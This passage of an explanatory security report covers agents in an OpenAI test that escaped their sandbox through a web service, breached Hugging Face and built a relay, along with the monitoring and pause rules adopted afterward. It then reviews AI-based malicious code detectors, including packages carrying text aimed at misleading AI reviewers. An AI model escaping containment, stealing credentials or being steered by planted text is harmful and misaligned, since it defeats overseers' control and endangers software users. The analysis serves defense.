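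High-risk workloads may not reach the internet directly or through another service, except for one that supplies stored copies of web pages. Some other workloads may get permission to fetch live pages through it. In May, agents used an earlier web service of this kind to create a repository on Hugging Face and set up a relay there. OpenAI says the new service has tighter controls and that its own models will regularly attack the defenses to look for gaps.

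OpenAI has also extended its monitoring of agents' written reasoning to tests like this one. It says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used its knowledge of the incident to get better at spotting such behavior, and the next incident may look different.

For the most severe alerts, responders must now pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This addresses the failure on 27 June, when responders correctly worked out what the agents were doing but let them continue. OpenAI is also documenting who must be told about such behavior and who can stop a run.

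Removing Artifactory closes the route the agent used, but the machines still have to get their container images from another source, and the plan does not mention checking the images' digests or signatures.

### A dramatic shift, or an old playbook run faster?

OpenAI calls groups of attacking agents a "dramatic shift in offensive attacker capability". It argues that defenders can no longer assume that an attack needs constant human direction or that attackers have limited attention. Agents can pursue many routes at once and combine weaknesses that look harmless on their own.

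Security specialists at the SANS Institute, which trains people in computer security, were less impressed. In a July panel summarized in *Stop Freaking Out and Start Fixing Things*, Joshua Wright said the attack used no new techniques. Escaping a sandbox, stealing credentials and moving from machine to machine are all familiar, and the agents sometimes repeated the same actions pointlessly. He rated them well below the best human attackers. The Internet Storm Center also considered the attacker's "speed and autonomy" to be the new element. Rob T. Lee, writing for the institute, added persistence, since an agent can keep trying after repeated failures.

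The two sides disagree less than they seem to. OpenAI concedes that agents "do not rewrite the rules" of intrusions and recommends familiar defenses, such as limited permissions and separated networks. At the SANS panel, Rich Mogull did consider one behavior new: many agents attacking together. METR's count of about 700 agents, published a month later, strengthens his point.

SANS is right about the techniques, but "only faster" understates what the agents did to the proxy. They repeatedly found flaws that its maker did not know about. Skilled people can do that too, but few organizations plan for an intruder who finds a new way through the same product within two days of a repair. Defenders can no longer count on having time between a patch and the next attack.

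The Internet Storm Center also suspected that OpenAI's story was partly marketing, since an escaped model makes a company's technology look powerful. That caution was reasonable in July, before outsiders had investigated. But Hugging Face had already detected the intrusion independently, and METR's work has since supported the central facts.

The test does not show what such an attack would cost someone else. JFrog puts the whole chain of events at 3 million GPU hours, or about 340 years on a single GPU. OpenAI had also removed its usual restraints. It later found that its standard ChatGPT setup and instructions could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test, but a criminal with a comparable model could leave those instructions out.

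## AI systems that review code and packages for malice

BewAIre, the system that flagged hackerbot-claw's first pull request at Datadog, uses language models to judge whether a proposed change looks malicious. Datadog handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, most of them too routine for anyone to study closely, and an attacker needs a reviewer to miss only one malicious change.

### How BewAIre reviews a change

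Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues describe the first version of the system in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*. It gives a language model the lines that a pull request adds or removes, along with details such as the author and the type of repository, and asks whether the change is malicious and why. The model's judgment got worse on very long changes, so the system splits those into pieces and treats the whole change as malicious if the model flags any piece.

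Doutre, Peronnet and colleagues describe a newer version with two stages in *From single pull requests to full software packages*. A cheap model first checks whether anything looks suspicious. If something does, a more capable model investigates as an agent; otherwise, the review ends. The agent can open other files, look at the author's past contributions and check whether a new dependency imitates a popular package. In hackerbot-claw's case, it also found that the account was seven days old and had no followers.

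The second stage can't catch what the first misses. Early on, the cheap model accepted web addresses that merely resembled Datadog's. The engineers fixed this with an ordinary program that compares addresses with a list of likely imitations.

A verdict of "malicious" creates an alert in Datadog's security monitoring. The incident response team reviews the alert and escalates it if necessary, according to Hamsen and colleagues. By then, code from the pull request may already have run, as it did in the hackerbot-claw attack.

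BewAIre also reviews packages. Every ten minutes it checks npm and PyPI for new releases of packages that Datadog or its customers use. The investigating agent gets an outline of the package and opens only the files it selects, and people review whatever it flags. In May 2026 it caught a malicious release of node-ipc, a JavaScript package, within five minutes, and Datadog published the finding to its customers less than 50 minutes later.

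### What Datadog's figures mean

The early prototypes flagged more than 10% of harmless changes, which would be about 1,000 false alarms a week at Datadog's current volume. Lamb and colleagues report that after six months of work on the instructions and test examples, the rate was below 0.03%, or about three a week.

They also report accuracy above 99.3% on several hundred test changes, but when most changes are harmless, a system can score well by approving everything. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of malicious changes caught and the share of harmless changes passed, was above 93.5%. If nearly all the harmless changes passed, BewAIre may have missed up to 13% of the malicious ones.

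Adding the second stage cut false alarms from 17 to zero on a set of 690 changes and left a single error. But a system that wrongly flags 0.3% of harmless changes would have about a 13% chance of raising no false alarms in 690 tries, and it would raise 30 a week at Datadog.

Doutre and colleagues report that BewAIre detected 95.5% of confirmed malicious packages. They call the false-alarm rate low but give no number. Datadog ran these tests on its own system, which it has begun to offer to customers. Some of the test attacks were already public, so the models' training data may have included descriptions of them. The company says the system is "not foolproof".

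### Rules, learned detectors and test runs

An older method searches code for patterns known from earlier malware. It is fast, but it misses whatever its rules don't describe and flags harmless code that matches them. *One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) reports that PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because of the overwhelming number of false alarms.

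They tested GuardDog, a scanner that uses such rules, on a public collection of about 6,600 Python packages. With false alarms limited to 1% of the harmless packages, it found only 6.6% of the malicious ones. Their own detector, a much simpler program than a language model, found 95%. It learns from examples which features, such as sensitive commands and encoded text, tend to appear in malware.

The learned detector's detection rate fell to 24% when the researchers disguised the malicious code without changing what it did. Training on disguised examples brought the rate back up to 87%. On real PyPI releases from late 2024, the retrained detector found only about 69% of the malicious packages, so results on a tidy public collection can greatly overstate how well a detector works in practice.

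Another approach is to run the package in isolation and watch what it does. This complements reading the code well, because disguised code still has to act at some point. But it is slow, some malware stays inactive in test environments, and a scanner that runs packages can lose its own credentials, as one did in Anthropic's test.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

Montaruli and colleagues collected 91,949 PyPI releases over 37 days in spring 2025, or about 2,485 a day. They counted 216 (0.23%) as malicious, or about six a day. A scanner that caught all six and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would raise about 25 false alarms a day. About four out of five alerts would then be false, even though the scanner would classify 99% of releases correctly.

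Their detector gives each release a score, and its users choose how high a score should trigger an alert. A stricter setting reduces false alarms but misses more malware:

| Permitted false-alarm rate | Malicious releases found, out of 216 | False alarms per day | Share of alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 | 247 | 2% |
| 1% | 180 | 21 | 19% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 2.2 | 53% |
| 0.05% | 77 | 0.9 | 69% |

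PyPI's maintainers had told earlier researchers that they could spend about 20 minutes a week on such alerts. At a minute each, the false alarms at the 0.1% setting would take 15 minutes, which Montaruli and colleagues consider acceptable. But checking the correct alerts as well brings the total to about 33 minutes. The 1% setting would take three hours a week and find almost twice as much malware, which seems worthwhile for a registry that can pay a reviewer.

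The true detection rates are probably somewhat lower than the table suggests. The researchers took their count of malicious releases from public databases and from packages their detectors had flagged, so malware that nobody noticed counts as harmless.

A company can choose a more sensitive setting because it only has to check the packages it uses. For one large software company, the 10% setting raised 46 false alarms in 37 days, or just over one a day. No attack hit any of the company's dependencies in that time, so the trial didn't show how many attacks the detector would catch.

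There is no published evidence that BewAIre's 0.03% false-alarm rate for pull requests also holds for packages, which are usually much longer. If it did, BewAIre would raise less than one false alarm a day on all of PyPI, alongside five or six correct alerts, which would be excellent.

### How well do language models detect malice?

*An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, each with various instructions and settings, on 103 files, ten of them malicious. The models seldom missed a malicious file but often flagged harmless ones. In 51% of the configurations, more than half of the alerts were false.

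Detection would be harder in real use because malicious code is much rarer there. The test had about nine harmless files for each malicious one, while Montaruli and colleagues found about 425 harmless releases per malicious release on PyPI. If a model caught all ten malicious files in the test and wrongly flagged ten harmless ones, half of its alerts would be correct. With the same error rates on PyPI, about one alert in 47 would be correct.

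The models' scores also depended heavily on their instructions. Most models did much worse when shown a few solved examples, which often help with other tasks. One model went from finding nothing to making no mistakes when a single setting changed. Most of the 13 models were fairly small. GPT-4.1, the only commercial one, made almost no errors. Ryan and colleagues warn that the models may have seen these public packages in training, which could inflate the scores. They recommend using language models to choose packages for people to examine, not to explain what a package does.

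*PRWeaver* (Wang, Cheng and Xie, 2026) tested six AI review systems on 208 malicious changes to ten real projects. The changes were newly created, so the models had not seen them in training, although they may have seen the projects. The systems caught between 42% and 79% of the attacks when given each one whole, and Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught the most. When the researchers made the attacks harder to recognize, its rate fell to between 66% and 69%, and the weakest system's rate fell to between 29% and 34%.

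Some of the failures came from poor judgment. In one case the reviewer described the dangerous changes correctly but raised no alarm because it took them for a deliberate compromise between security and convenience. The study tested subtle changes that weaken a program's security, not packages that openly steal passwords, and it did not measure false alarms. Its results are probably a better guide to a careful attack by a contributor than BewAIre's 95.5% on confirmed malware.

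Models can also do better when they have less to read. In *MalTotal*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested one model on 250 malicious projects in five programming languages. A quarter of the projects were too long for the model to read in full, and it missed 4.1% of the others. When people picked out the relevant lines, the model could read those from every project and missed 0.5%.

MalTotal selects such lines automatically, starting from sensitive operations and tracing the code that leads to them. On 2,168 repositories, this cut the cost of analysis from $86.25 to $5.19. In a larger search, it scanned 120,000 GitHub repositories for $338 and found 564 malicious ones that were previously unknown, so memorized malware reports can't explain those finds.

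### Packages written to mislead AI reviewers

Attackers now write some packages with AI reviewers in mind. In late 2025, Koi Security found a malicious npm package containing text aimed at AI reviewers. Koi doesn't know whether the text fooled any tool, but its own scanner flagged the package because of the text. A legitimate package has little reason to contain such text, so it can be a useful warning sign.

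Misleading text affects some reviewers in controlled tests. *SEVRA-BENCH* (Melo, Fogliato and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI reviewers on about 1,000 harmful changes with deceptive descriptions. The strongest reviewers rejected most of them, but weaker ones rejected fewer than 35% when the descriptions were especially effective. These rates make weak reviewers look worse than they are, because the researchers kept only changes that had already fooled at least one of two weak models. But the changes also reintroduced publicly known flaws, which may have been in the models' training data, so the researchers suspect that reviewers would do worse on new flaws.

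Cohen (2026), in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, gave several AI systems a real malicious file from the Shai-Hulud campaign. Some identified the malware, while others returned no verdict. An automated scanner that treats "no verdict" as "nothing found" would let such a file through. Cohen recommends sending files that get no verdict to another kind of scanner or to a person, and notes that ordinary rules could have caught this file.

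Nobody knows how often this works outside tests, according to *The Package Was Not Hiding Malware. It Was Training the Reviewer* (Wes, 2026). A successful deception would look like an ordinary approval, so the absence of known cases isn't very reassuring.

### Malicious packages that outlasted the warnings

The package that Koi found imitated a popular tool for checking JavaScript code. Another scanner, an OpenSSF project, had identified version 1.1.6 as malicious in February 2024, and public databases listed that version, but npm did not remove it. The publisher kept releasing new versions, and when Koi examined version 1.2.1 nearly two years later, no database listed that version. The Hacker News (2025) reported that the package had 18,988 downloads and was still available.

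A developer who checked version 1.2.1 against the public warnings would have found nothing. The database entry was correct but covered too few versions, since no version of the package had a legitimate function. A warning for the whole package would have protected developers who checked, and removing the package would also have protected those who didn't.

eSecurity Planet's *Malicious npm Packages Hit 40,000 Downloads as Advisory Gaps Persist* (2026) reports that public advisories also missed some of the eight npm packages in the long campaign discovered in October 2026. Download counts include downloads by automated systems, so the packages' 40,000 downloads don't show how many people the malware harmed.

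When a package is updated, BewAIre saves money by examining only the new code. This is sensible if the earlier version was harmless, but if BewAIre wrongly cleared that version, the mistake can carry over to the next one. Reviewing all the code in each release would help catch such mistakes, but it would cost more.

### Will defenders or attackers gain more?

Defenders can see every public release and have a model review each one. Datadog estimates that a review costs 2.5 cents for a typical package and 7.2 cents for one at about the 90th percentile of size. Even at the higher price, reviewing every release on PyPI would cost about $180 a day. One correct alert can protect all of a package's users. Defenders can also rescan old releases when a better model comes out, so malware missed in 2023 may still be caught in 2026, though too late for the people who installed it in between.

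Attackers have access to many of the same models that defenders use. They can test a package privately and publish it only once it passes, so the registry receives only the finished version. Montaruli and colleagues simulated an attacker who could see the detector's scores and adjust packages in response, which lowered the detection rate from 95% to 24%. Attackers can also submit many packages. If a reviewer catches 95.5% of malicious packages and its mistakes are independent, an attacker who submits 20 different packages has a 60% chance of getting at least one past it.

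In the same experiment, the simulated attacker tried again against the retrained detector, which still caught 87%. This is encouraging for defenders, but the attacker used only kinds of disguise covered in the detector's training, and real attackers can invent others.

An attacker with a copy of the model still doesn't have Datadog's instructions or its collection of past attacks, and can't easily give a new account years of honest history. Combining AI review with fixed rules and isolated test runs should make private testing even less useful.

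Defenders therefore seem likely to gain most against mass-produced malware, which has to get past many companies' scanners. A patient contributor like Jia Tan has to satisfy only one project's reviewers, and even the best system tested in *PRWeaver* missed about a fifth of the attacks when it was shown each attack in full.
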